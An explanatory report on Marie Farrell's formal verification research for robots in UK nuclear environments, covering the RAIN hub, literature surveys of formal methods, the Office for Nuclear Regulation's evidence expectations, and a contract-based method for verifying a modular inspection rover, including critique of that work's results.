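# Marie Farrell's formal verification work for robots in nuclear environments

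## What was Farrell's part in the nuclear robotics hub, and why are such robots hard to verify?

Marie Farrell is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who applies formal methods to the software of autonomous robots. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and for proving, or exhaustively checking, that it does so. Part of her work concerns robots that inspect, handle and dismantle things at nuclear sites, in places where radiation keeps people out. This work dates from her time in a public research programme called Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN).

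### The hub and its robots

RAIN started in the autumn of 2017 with £12 million from the government's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) managed this funding and that of three other robotics hubs. Barry Lennox, a professor of control engineering at the University of Manchester, led the hub, and its partners included six other universities (Oxford, Liverpool, Sheffield, Nottingham, Lancaster and Bristol) and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), according to Manchester's *Manchester leading the way in robotics and AI for nuclear industry* (2017). The first phase ran to March 2021. UKAEA lists three problems the hub worked on for industry: remote handling, remote inspection and the safety case. Lennox (2021) reported that by September 2021 the hub had nine universities and an extra £2.5 million for another twelve months.

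The case for using robots is based largely on the drawbacks of sending people in. Protective suits make workers clumsy and slow, and the suits become waste. The RAIN Hub cited an estimate that decommissioning one plant at Sellafield, THORP, would take more than a million suited entries. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) note in *Safe-ROS* that Sellafield as a whole accounts for about 85% of the UK's nuclear waste.

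Most of the hub's deployments were inspections. A wheeled robot carried radiation detectors into the hall of the JET fusion experiment to measure gamma intensity, and a walking robot, Spot, carried similar instruments around Chernobyl. At Dounreay in Scotland, engineers tried a small remotely operated vehicle and then built a successor, Lyra, which surveyed a duct under the floor, according to World Nuclear News' *UK developing robots to assist with decommissioning*. For handling, Lennox (2022) describes a robotic glovebox (a sealed cabinet for work on radioactive material) with teleoperated and autonomous modes. Some of the partners have since continued as RAICo, which UKAEA's *RAICo* describes as a collaboration with the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, Sellafield Ltd, Manchester and AWE.

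### What Farrell did there

On her University of Liverpool staff page from those years, Farrell described herself as a research associate working primarily on FAIR-SPACE, a sister hub for space robots, but also participating in RAIN and in ORCA, the hub for offshore robots. She had come from Maynooth University in Ireland, where her doctorate dealt with making the specification language Event-B work with other such languages.

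RAIN employed Matt Luckcuck for this work, first at Liverpool and then at Manchester, according to his University of Nottingham page. The RAIN Hub's third-year report lists him as lead researcher, and he led the hub's workshops and white paper with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Farrell contributed to the nuclear work mainly through papers she wrote with Luckcuck and a small group around him: Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, both now at Manchester, Rafael Cardoso, now at Aberdeen, and Angelo Ferrando, now at Modena and Reggio Emilia. Several of these papers acknowledge all three hubs, so it makes little sense to divide their results between nuclear and space funding.

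Farrell is now a Royal Academy of Engineering Research Fellow and lecturer at Manchester. Her fellowship is again on space robots, and the Academy's *Research Fellowships 2022* lists its themes as requirements, combining different verification methods, and assurance. She continues to work on nuclear robots as a second line of research, including a 2025 paper with Benjumea and Dennis.

### The vocabulary, on one robot

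That paper illustrates most of the terms used in this field. Benjumea and colleagues programmed a small four-wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, to carry out an inspection in a simulated nuclear waste storage room, and also tested it in a laboratory.

A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, as with the remotely operated vehicle at Dounreay. An autonomous robot makes decisions in software, as the Scout Mini does when it plans its own path to an inspection point. In many robots, the operator and the software share the planning.

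The Scout Mini runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for building robot software from separate modules, called nodes, that exchange messages. One node turns the laser scanner's three-dimensional points into a flat scan. Another estimates where the robot is on the map, and a third plans the path and sends speed commands.

An agent is a component that makes high-level decisions from beliefs, goals and plans that the programmer has written out explicitly. The Scout Mini's agent is used only to stop the robot when it is too close to an obstacle. When the scanner reports something too near, the agent adds the belief that the robot is too close and stops it. This is based on the requirement that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

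Formal methods turn a sentence like this into logic. One way to write the rule is G(close → X stop), where G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step". There are then three main ways to check it:

- **Model checking** explores every state that a model or program can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. Benjumea and colleagues ran a model checker called AJPF on the agent's own code.
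- **Theorem proving** shows by logical proof that a property holds, usually with software support. They used the verifier Dafny in this way for the code that joins the agent to the rest of the robot.
- **Runtime verification** happens while the robot is working. A monitor compares its behaviour with the specification, and could for instance raise an alarm if the Scout Mini kept rolling towards a drum 4 cm away.

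All three are forms of verification. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) uses an old pair of questions to distinguish verification (is one building the product right?) from validation (is one building the right product?). A proof that the robot stops at 5 cm does not show that 5 cm is far enough. The developer must answer both questions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given place. For the Scout Mini, the model-checking result would be one piece of evidence, alongside the hazard analysis and the laboratory tests.

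### Why these robots are hard to verify

Physical tests of a robot take a long time to set up, and early in development they can injure the testers, as Luckcuck notes. They also cover only some of the situations the software could get into. Simulation removes the danger, and Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. But because the study covered only bugs that the field tests had already exposed, it doesn't show how many bugs both methods would miss.

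A mathematical proof can cover every case, but only within a model, and that model has to include the robot's surroundings. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2018 in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). They found that some researchers left the environment out, while others assumed that it was static and known in advance. Neither approach suits an old nuclear building well. The difference between the model and the real place is called the reality gap, and a model detailed enough to close it is often too large to check.

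They describe one line of work that addresses this. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, KeYmaera, to prove that a ground robot would not collide with fixed or moving obstacles. The tool carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. They later accounted for imperfect sensors and generated runtime monitors from the proved model, because no model matches reality exactly. This seems to be the right use of a monitor, because the proof holds as long as its assumptions do, and the monitor detects when they fail.

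Learned components are harder to verify because a neural network has no written rules to inspect, and it may classify two images differently even though a person sees no difference between them. Luckcuck recommends confining such components to tasks like recognising objects, where explicit rules are hard to write, and leaving high-level decisions to software that people can read. The architecture should also keep a mistake in a learned component from spreading. The Scout Mini's stopping agent follows a similar plan, since it oversees navigation software that is probabilistic and unverified. However, the agent still depends on the laser scanner and will not stop for a pipe that the scanner misses. Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the sensor processing.

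In their June 2026 workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, partly because of unpredictable environments and black-box components.

### The argument for combining methods

The remaining difficulty is that one robot contains very different kinds of parts. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) argued in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that only a combination of formal methods will therefore suffice for robots. A learning component may need statistical analysis, while a vision component may need testing and an autonomous decision-maker may need model checking, and verifiers must then combine the results.

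In their nuclear example, a robotic arm examines a piece of debris while a second, mobile robot monitors the arm, calibrates it and repairs it if it breaks. An engineer might write a verified mathematical specification for one robot and model-check the source code of the other. The pair may still behave in ways that neither robot does alone, so verifying them together could require a third method. They admitted that it was unclear how to link results for the individual robots with results for the pair.

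The methods also make up for each other's weaknesses. Model checking can work directly on program code and finds bugs quickly, but the number of states grows so fast that memory runs out. For one model of a domestic robot in the survey, checking each safety property took about 10,000 megabytes of memory. Theorem proving avoids this growth and produces an argument that a certifier can follow step by step, but it generally needs an abstract specification instead of the code, and an expert to operate the prover.

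Farrell and her co-authors supported combining methods with a handful of bespoke cases. In one, researchers verified a platoon of driverless vehicles using AJPF for the agent's decisions, a second tool for timing and a separate treatment of space. Farrell and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general framework, that combining methods adds complexity, and that someone must check the combined model itself. The paper therefore makes a good case that single methods fall short, and a more tentative one that combinations will work on a real robot. In practice, it suggests starting with ROS and stating what each node assumes and guarantees, in whatever logic suits that node. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues developed this into a method in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020), and *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies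 it to a nuclear waste store.

### What researchers were using, in 2018 and since

The 2018 argument drew on a larger survey that the group was still completing, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2019. Luckcuck and Farrell contributed equally to it, and Dennis, Clare Dixon and Fisher were the other authors. On 21 May 2018 they searched Google Scholar for work on the formal modelling, specification and verification of robotic systems, checking the first five pages of results for papers from 2007 onwards. They looked at 156 papers and judged 63 to be in scope.

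Model checking was the most common method, with 31 papers (Luckcuck and colleagues count 32, but list one twice). Theorem proving and runtime monitoring had three papers each, and eight papers integrated several formal methods. Luckcuck and colleagues attributed the popularity of model checking to its automation and to how easy it is to explain to people without training in formal methods. In a short companion paper, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues add reasons why robot developers avoided formal methods altogether. Developers saw them as a complicated extra step that lengthened a project without adding to the product's value. Good tools were often missing, and models tended to work with only one tool. Even after verifying a model, developers still had to show that the program implemented it correctly,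 a problem the paper calls the "last link".

Farrell and Luckcuck returned to the subject with two colleagues in Norway in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025). They searched three sources with much broader terms and found 20,764 results. Removing duplicates and filtering titles, abstracts and keywords left 428 papers, and further reading cut these to 181.

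| Method | 2007–2018 survey (63 papers) | 2007–2024 survey (181 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 3 | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Formal synthesis of plans or controllers | no separate count | 17 plans, 15 controllers |
| Several formal methods combined | 8 (13%) | 31 (17%) |

A paper can count in more than one row. Formal synthesis means automatically generating a robot's plan or controller from a specification. The first survey did not count it separately.

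The two surveys in the table are not a clean before and after, because the second also covers the years of the first. The 2025 search also asked for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, which the earlier one had not, and that alone could raise the figures for all three. Azaiez and colleagues warn that comparing the surveys is not straightforward. The rise in combined methods from 13% to 17% is especially small, and three more such papers among the original 63 would have erased it. However, the new search may well have missed papers on combined methods, because it left out the database of Springer, which publishes the proceedings of the conference on integrated formal methods.

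The second survey's year-by-year counts are a better guide. Papers on runtime verification became much more common from 2013, and those on theorem proving became more common in recent years, perhaps as a complement to model checking where there are too many states. From 2009 onwards, at least one paper a year combined methods. The whole field was growing, so these counts show more activity but not necessarily a larger share of papers for any method.

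The first survey mentioned learned components only briefly, as notoriously difficult to verify. Of the 181 papers in the later survey, 31 applied formal methods to at least one learned component. The number per year has trended upward since 2018, but the highest was only six, in 2024.

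## What evidence does the UK nuclear regulator expect for a robot?

The company that runs a nuclear site has to argue that its work there is safe, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge the argument. ONR has no list of tests that a robot must pass, so the evidence a robot needs depends on its job and on how much harm its failure could cause.

### Principles and a safety case

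Nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. The licence holder must also reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The law sets this goal, and the licence holder must work out how to meet it. A robot's manufacturer can supply evidence, but the licence holder remains responsible for the safety argument because it cannot hand over its main responsibility for safety.

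ONR's inspectors assess that argument against the principles in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). ONR put a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation this year. Most of the principles are not legal requirements. Inspectors choose the ones that fit the case, and a licence holder may take a different approach if it can show the result is equally safe. ONR also warns designers that the principles alone are not sufficient as design standards.

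The safety case should link claims to evidence through arguments. For a robot in a waste store, one claim might be that it will not damage a drum. The argument could be that the robot always stops in time, and the evidence could include a proof about its software and a measurement of its braking distance. ONR expects more detail where the risk is greater, which it calls a graded approach.

### More evidence for more important functions

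To apply the graded approach, a licence holder sorts its safety functions into categories A, B and C, with A the most important. It then gives the equipment that performs each function a class from 1 to 3. ONR explains this step in a technical assessment guide known as TAG 094. A second guide, TAG 046, deals with software. In this guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the expectations rise with the class:

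| Function and equipment | Chance of failing when needed | Best claim ONR would normally accept | Analysis of the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | As for class 2, plus boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors |
| Category B, class 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Design review, plus control flow and data flow |
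| Category C, class 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Design review |

The last column gives ONR's examples, not fixed rules. A "formal inspection" here is a structured review by people and involves no proof. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, because ONR does not think current techniques can justify a better figure.

If a licence holder claims that a computer-based system will fail less often than about three times in ten, ONR expects two kinds of support. The first is "production excellence", which means good standards, quality management and a test of every function, with checking by people outside the design team. The second is "independent confidence building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. If that team finds many faults, the licence holder has to correct them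 and also go back through the production process to find out whether similar errors occurred elsewhere.

ONR also recommends statistical testing, which can require a large number of tests. If a system fails on demand with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is no worse than 1 in 10,000, the tester needs (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ to fall to 0.01, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For a failure probability of 1 in 100, the same confidence takes about 460 tests.

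ONR accepts these tests only for systems that act on demand, and every test must start from the same state. A robot's emergency stop could meet both conditions, but its navigation software runs continuously and builds up a history as the robot moves, so it would need other evidence.

ONR wrote TAG 046 mainly for "safety systems", which exist only to respond to faults, such as reactor protection systems. "Safety-related" systems do operational work and also benefit safety. The agent that stops the Scout Mini looks more like a safety system, and a robot's navigation software looks more like a safety-related one. Neither label determines the class, so the licence holder still has to work out what a collision could release and whether anything else would prevent it.

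### Why the guidance is hard to turn into logic

This flexibility helps a company with an unusual robot, but it makes it harder to prove that the robot complies. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) explains that formal verification needs rules precise enough to translate into logic. Driving and flying have such rules because human drivers and pilots already follow them. Rizaldi and colleagues had formalised traffic rules for autonomous vehicles with the theorem prover Isabelle, and Webster and colleagues had used model checking and simulation to generate certification evidence for pilotless aircraft.

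Nuclear applications vary more, so the sector developed general principles instead, which let a regulator assess a new kind of machine. But Luckcuck and Farrell found ONR's guides "more descriptive than prescriptive" and hard to use as a specification. ONR also had no guidance specific to autonomous systems at the time.

One of ONR's principles is that a safety system's design should avoid complexity. A model checker can search for a moment when the Scout Mini breaks its 5 cm rule, but it can't check "avoid complexity" this way because the principle doesn't become true or false at any point in a run. A few principles are closer to a rule that a model checker could test. In the 2026 draft, ONR expects that critical safety functions on a power reactor should not depend on human action for about 30 minutes after a fault, except in cases that the licence holder can justify.

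Luckcuck and Farrell were right that ONR's principles are difficult to formalise, but formalising them may be the wrong goal. ONR wrote the principles for inspectors, so the licence holder still has to derive specific requirements for its robot, and a verifier can formalise those. The more serious gap was in engineering practice. Luckcuck and Farrell concluded from two workshops with ONR that there was no standard good practice for building autonomous robots in a way that allows robust verification.

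### The workshops with ONR

Academics, nuclear operators, robot developers and ONR staff attended the workshops. At the first, in September 2018, speakers from RAIN, ONR and a University of York programme on assuring autonomy introduced safety assessment and ways to verify autonomous robots. The second, in April 2019, used case studies from UKAEA, the National Nuclear Laboratory, Sellafield and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, according to Luckcuck's *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (2022).

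Two of the four case studies were laser cutting systems, and two were for remote handling or maintenance. Some were already in operation and others were proposals. For each, participants discussed the hazards of the current system and how people controlled them, then did the same for an autonomous version. This was a sensible way to separate the risks of autonomy from those of a laser or a heavy arm.

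Luckcuck and Farrell describe several concerns from the discussions:

- A safety assessment may have to cover more places than the one where the robot works, because staff also need to transport, clean and maintain it.
- A robot that breaks down can bring people back into the hazard it was meant to keep them out of. Its hardware and software therefore need to be highly reliable, especially over a long deployment.
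- Workers might lose jobs, or become complacent and so less safe.

The second concern complicates the usual idea that stopping puts a robot in a safe state. Stopping is a good response to an obstacle, but someone may have to retrieve a robot that stops permanently in a high-radiation cell. A safety case would therefore have to cover recovery as well as collision.

Farrell co-organised a separate workshop on the security of space robots in February 2019, which 29 people from universities and industry attended. Part of the problem there was a lack of authority, as some organisations disregarded the European Space Agency's launch rules. Luckcuck and Farrell considered UK nuclear regulation clearer, because ONR is responsible for checking any system on a nuclear site.

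### The 2021 white paper

The workshops led to a white paper in June 2021, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021). Its authors are Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and three members of ONR's staff: Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles. Farrell is not an author, though they cite the 2019 survey she co-wrote. They intended it for developers, as an addition to existing standards. It is guidance, and Luckcuck describes it as a basis for further consultation. The paper makes seven main recommendations:

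1. Assure both hardware and software. This includes checking whether the robot's materials, down to its lubricants, can withstand the radiation.
2. Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment, such as biased training data or monitoring that turns into surveillance of workers.
3. Combine several verification methods, and use the strongest on the components that matter most to safety.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
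5. Define the robot's tasks and missions clearly.
6. Check the robot while it is running as well as before deployment.
7. Trace each requirement through the design and into the finished system.

For the third recommendation, the paper cites the "corroborative" approach that Webster and colleagues developed for teams of humans and robots. It combines proof, simulation and physical tests. The developer compares the results and revises whatever disagrees. Suppose a proof assumes that a robot can stop within 3 cm, but it takes 6 cm in a laboratory test. The proof may still be valid for the model, but the developer has to change the model or the robot and check again.

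The paper does not call for proving a whole robot correct. This keeps the work manageable, as long as the developer has correctly identified which components matter to safety.

#### Robots under human control

The white paper uses the existing workplace as the baseline for robots that people control. The robot's working environment should have safety constraints similar to those of the existing one, adjusted for the robot's different speed, reach and strength. The robot should do the job at least as safely as a trained worker. Developers should also show, through human factors assessments or user studies, that operators are competent and confident in using it.

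Software can limit speed and force even when the operator tries to exceed the limits, and these limiters are good candidates for strong verification. The software can also create a "logical barrier", a buffer zone that stops the robot before it reaches a physical wall and gets stuck. The developer can set the zone's width by calculating how far a robot moving at full speed travels while it reacts and brakes.

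One principle allows people physically close to the robot only after someone has demonstrated that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance", including failures. This principle seems too strong, because tests cannot demonstrate such safety, a proof can do so only within its assumptions, and ALARP does not require certainty. In practice, it probably means keeping people away from any robot powerful enough to hurt them.

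#### What autonomy adds

Autonomous robots have to meet all of these principles and several more. The authors recommend handing over decisions in stages, starting with a remote-controlled robot and automating a few tasks at a time. For an important task, the software could at first only recommend decisions, so that workers can compare them with their own before it controls anything. At first, the robot should also stay behind the existing physical barriers.

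Remote control should remain available as a backup. The control link is then part of the system, so the developer has to show that it is safe too. The backup also depends on the operator. In its 2026 draft principles, ONR asks designers to consider how much time and information people need to take over when an automatic function fails. An operator who has watched a reliable robot for months may become complacent and need more of both, a concern raised at the workshops.

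For learned components, the authors recommend a "governor", a simpler and more analysable component that checks the output before it can affect the robot's actions. For example, if a neural network classifies an object as safe to grip, the governor might still block a grip above a set force. It can enforce this limit without analysing the image, but it cannot tell whether the network identified the object correctly. The authors also advise against letting a robot keep learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary.

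Each task should have preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. For an inspection, a precondition might be that the robot knows its position and has enough battery to return. A postcondition might be that it has taken a reading at the right place. The developer also describes the steps in between, for example as a flowchart, and adds a fallback for failure. Verification then checks the program against both the conditions and the described steps.

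These task definitions are a practical answer to the problem Luckcuck and Farrell raised the year before. A developer can write precise conditions for one robot's tasks even if ONR's principles stay general. The developer still has to argue that those conditions are enough for safety, which takes engineering judgement.

### AI guidance since 2021

In 2024 ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published principles for AI in the nuclear sector. The 27-page paper's subjects include human and organisational factors, adding AI to existing systems, and managing AI from design to deployment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. The regulators also say that the care a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

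Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, extends this scheme. Adelard rates the relative risk as low for systems that only inform or advise, medium for those with limited control and high for fully autonomous ones. It also considers whether monitors or people would notice a failure. If a failure would significantly affect a safety function, the risk is medium when the failure is detectable and high when it is not. This supports using governors, but only for failures they can detect. Adelard recommends developing assurance techniques for limited control before attempting full autonomy, much like the staged approach of 2021.

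ONR has also tried the questions on specific applications. In September 2025 it received £261,028 from the government for a project on AI that interprets images and classifies data (ONR, 2025). The project used "regulatory sandboxing", in which regulators and companies discuss how to assure a proposed system before anyone applies to use it. ONR announced the results in May 2026 (ONR, 2026).

ONR's report *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two applications of supervised machine learning. ONR and its partners found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing rules, and concluded that goal-setting regulation suits AI. They also noted that AI had few operational uses in nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions, and that recognised agreement on how to assure it may be lacking. A licence holder may therefore need extra protective measures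 during commissioning and early operation. These findings are useful for a robot's vision system, but the project did not test how to assure a complete autonomous robot.

### Does ONR ask for formal methods?

ONR allows formal methods as evidence but does not generally require them. In its software guidance, ONR mentions mathematical proof as one possible way to compare class 1 machine code with its specification. For complex hardware such as microprocessors, it accepts either a long record of fault-free use or a rigorous formal proof combined with thorough testing. It also refers inspectors to international guidance that covers formal methods. The 2026 draft principle on programmable safety systems calls for appropriate standards, quality management and independent assessment, but does not mention formal methods.

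The newer AI documents do not create a requirement either. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that their joint paper is neither requirements nor guidance, and ONR states that the sandbox report is not a formal regulatory position. The 2021 white paper still gives the clearest recommendation, which is that developers should consider formal methods where they apply, though it accepts that this will not always be practicable.

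A developer who uses formal methods therefore has to explain what those methods add. A proof produced during development could support production excellence, while an independent team's check of the finished software with a different tool could support confidence building. ONR expects an especially thorough demonstration of any new and unproven technique, so a team that uses an academic verification tool for a nuclear site would also need evidence that the tool works.

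## How can a robot built from different parts be verified as one system?

A developer may have a proof about a robot's decision-making and test runs for its navigation, and still not know what the two together show about the robot. After 2018, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher worked out a solution with colleagues. The developer writes a contract for every node, stating what the node assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. All the contracts are written in one shared logic, and the developer then uses them to reason about the whole robot.

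Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues sketched the idea in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019), with a planetary rover as the example, and Cardoso and colleagues published the first proof rules in 2020. Luckcuck, Farrell, Ferrando, Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher then developed the full method in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*. They released a first version in August 2022, and the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published a revised one online in August 2026. The RAIN Hub named Cardoso as lead researcher for this strand of its work.

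The team's main example is a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, in a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover must visit 12 waypoints and measure the radiation at each. A reading below 120 counts as green, one from 120 up to 250 as orange, and one of 250 or above as red. If the radiation is dangerous, the rover returns to the entrance, which is also the decontamination zone. Other researchers had built the simulation, and the team added an agent to make the high-level decisions. The example therefore tests whether a developer can add contracts to an existing robot.

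### The steps of the method

1. Simplify the map of the robot's software, by hand.
2. Write a contract for each node, by hand.
3. Combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole system, also by hand.
4. Verify each node against its contract with whatever method suits it.
5. Generate runtime monitors from the contracts automatically.

The last two steps can run in parallel, and a problem at any step may send the developer back to an earlier one.

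ROS can draw a graph of all the nodes in a robot and the links between them, but the graph is often too large to reason about. The team leaves out nodes that are irrelevant to the properties of interest and library nodes that many users have found reliable. They merge closely related nodes and add any components that run outside ROS. For the Jackal, this leaves four nodes. Localisation estimates where the rover is, Navigation drives it to a chosen point, the Radiation Sensor classifies readings, and the Agent decides what to do next.

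This simplification makes the later reasoning possible, but it also hides some of the risk. Navigation contains a widely used path planner called move_base, and the team relies on its reputation. A nuclear site would probably need better evidence than the planner's popularity among robot developers.

### What a contract contains

Every contract has the same form:

∀ *i*, *o* · A(*i*) ⇒ ◇G(*o*)

For every input *i* and output *o*, if the assumption A holds for the input, then the guarantee G eventually holds for the output. The diamond means "eventually", and G stands for the guarantee, not "at every moment". The team chose first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", because many engineers already know it.

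| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one position |
| Navigation | It receives exactly one position | It reports arrival at a point exactly when the Agent has sent the rover there and the estimated position matches |
| Radiation Sensor | The reading is zero or more | When told to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and outputs the right colour |
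| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It follows the three rules below |

The Agent's guarantees are easier to follow with names:

- **Inspect:** if the rover is at a waypoint that it has not inspected, the Agent orders an inspection.
- **Move on:** if the rover has inspected the waypoint and the status is green, the Agent sends it to the next one, or to the entrance if there are no more.
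- **Leave:** if the status is orange or red, or there is no next waypoint, the Agent sends the rover to the entrance.

Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a rover that waited an hour in red radiation before leaving would still satisfy its contract. The team accepts this for now and expects developers to add real-time limits later.

The team designed the ROS Contract Language (RCL) to make the contracts readable by a computer. An RCL file contains the logic in plain text, with keywords such as "forall", and links each variable to a ROS topic, a named channel for messages. A tool called Vanda reads the file and reports errors in its format. The RAIN Hub presented both as publicly available tools in its third-year report.

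### From four contracts to one property

The simplest proof rule chains two nodes. It has four premises, each of which must hold for all inputs and outputs:

- A₁(*i₁*) ⇒ ◇G₁(*o₁*)
- A₂(*i₂*) ⇒ ◇G₂(*o₂*)
- *o₁* = *i₂*
- G₁(*o₁*) ⇒ A₂(*i₂*)

The conclusion is A₁(*i₁*) ⇒ ◇G₂(*o₂*). This means that if node 1 receives an input that meets its assumption, node 2 will eventually produce an output that meets its guarantee. The rule applies when both nodes satisfy their contracts, node 1's output is node 2's input, and node 1's guarantee implies node 2's assumption. Other rules cover a node whose output branches to several others and a node that joins several inputs.

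On the Jackal, the chaining rule links Localisation to Navigation. Localisation guarantees exactly one position, which is what Navigation assumes, so their contracts are compatible. Because Localisation assumes nothing, Navigation's guarantee will eventually hold without further conditions.

The Agent takes input from both Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, so this step needs the joining rule. The sensor outputs one of three colours, which is all that the Agent assumes. The four contracts together therefore give:

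0 ≤ *r* ⇒ ◇G(Agent)

As long as the radiation reading, *r*, is not negative, the Agent will eventually act on its three rules. Its command then goes back to Navigation and the sensor, and the cycle starts again. The team's further rule for such loops requires every node to finish and produce a correct result for each input.

This property depends on all four nodes, so it does describe the whole system, but it is weaker than what the team wants from the rover. One requirement is that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint, unless high radiation ends the mission. As printed, Navigation's contract covers only the accuracy of its arrival reports and does not guarantee that the rover will arrive. A rover stuck forever behind a drum would never report arrival, so it would satisfy the contract but fail the mission. The Agent's program only prints "Failure" when a move fails, so it would not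 free the rover. People might then have to go in and fetch it, which was one of the worries at the ONR workshops.

The contracts also differ from the requirements on orange readings. One requirement is to inspect each waypoint unless the radiation there is red, but the Agent's rule for leaving also applies at orange. Leaving early may well be safer, but a derivation from the contracts cannot show which behaviour the site's operator wants.

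### Checking the four nodes

The derivation depends on each node keeping its contract, and the developer must check this separately. The link between a contract and its check is informal. Someone reads the contract and writes a test, or a property for a model checker, that seems to capture it. This informal link lets the team use very different methods, but it also allows mistakes that a formal link would prevent.

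#### Localisation

The team reviewed the code and found that the node's message format has room for only one position. This is enough to show that the node meets its contract, but not that the position is correct. Simulated runs would have added little, because the simulated sensors have no noise and the estimate never changes while the rover stands still. The team suggests that regulatory approval might require tests on a physical robot, with a time limit for the estimate to settle.

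#### Navigation

The team ran 47 simulated trips to random points in the store and compared the rover's final position with its goal. The error averaged 21.4 cm and ranged from 8 cm to 43 cm. They had set move_base to accept an error of 25 cm, and concluded that the node meets its contract.

The results do not support that conclusion. A contract applies to every trip, and at least one trip ended 18 cm outside the tolerance. Even if the 25 cm applied separately to each of the two map coordinates, the largest acceptable distance would be about 35 cm, and that trip would still have exceeded it. The paper doesn't give the number of trips that missed the tolerance.

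The printed standard deviation of 4 mm cannot be right either. The 47 trips averaged 21.4 cm, but one result was 8 cm and another was 43 cm. Those two results make the standard deviation at least about 3.7 cm, even if all the other trips ended almost exactly at the average. The 4 mm may be a misprint for 4 cm. But the team uses the small figure to argue that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal, and the individual results are now needed to support that argument.

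A larger sample would help too. Even if 47 independent trips had all succeeded, a tester could be 99% confident only that the failure rate was below about 9%. The contract should also include the tolerance, because it currently requires the estimated position to equal the goal exactly. A developer could then check whether a tolerance of 25 cm is tight enough to get a useful radiation reading and keep the robot far enough from the nearest drum.

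#### The Radiation Sensor

The team modelled this node as a short program that tests whether the reading is below 120 and, if not, whether it is below 250. They then used Hoare logic to prove by hand that the output is always the right colour. In Hoare logic, one writes down what is true before a program runs and works through it line by line to show what must be true afterwards. If the reading is below 120, the first test succeeds and the program outputs green. It cannot reach the other branches, which require a reading of at least 120. The proofs for orange and red work the same way.

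These proofs are convincing for such a small program. The full proofs in the paper's appendix use limits of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250, but the reasoning is the same for any two limits in ascending order. Still, a proof checker would have caught the mismatch. The "last link" from this model to the running code also has yet to be verified.

#### The Agent

The team wrote the Agent in the programming language Gwendolen and checked the program itself with AJPF. AJPF's property language has no "for all", so the team wrote each general rule as a separate property for each waypoint. One property for waypoint 4 is roughly that whenever the Agent believes that it was going to waypoint 4, that the move succeeded and that there is no danger, it will eventually believe that it is going to waypoint 5.

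The team noticed that this translation was too weak because the program's inspect action does not name a waypoint. A faulty agent could skip the inspection at waypoint 4, inspect waypoint 5, and still satisfy the property that an inspection eventually follows arrival at waypoint 4. They added a second version, which checks that the Agent records each waypoint as inspected. This is better, but the record shows only that the program reached that line, not that the sensor took a reading.

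Another remaining problem is that two of the contract's rules can conflict. Suppose the rover reaches waypoint 7, has not inspected it, and the status is orange. The inspect rule requires the command "inspect waypoint 7", while the leave rule requires "move to the entrance". The contract allows only one output command, so no program can obey both rules. The same clash occurs at waypoint 12 even when the status is green, because there is no next waypoint.

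The model check did not expose this because the team checked a different property. Their version of the inspect rule applies only when the Agent believes there is no danger and is not already heading for the entrance. The contract contains neither condition. The checked property is more sensible, but it is weaker than the guarantee used in the system-level derivation, so the model check does not establish that guarantee.

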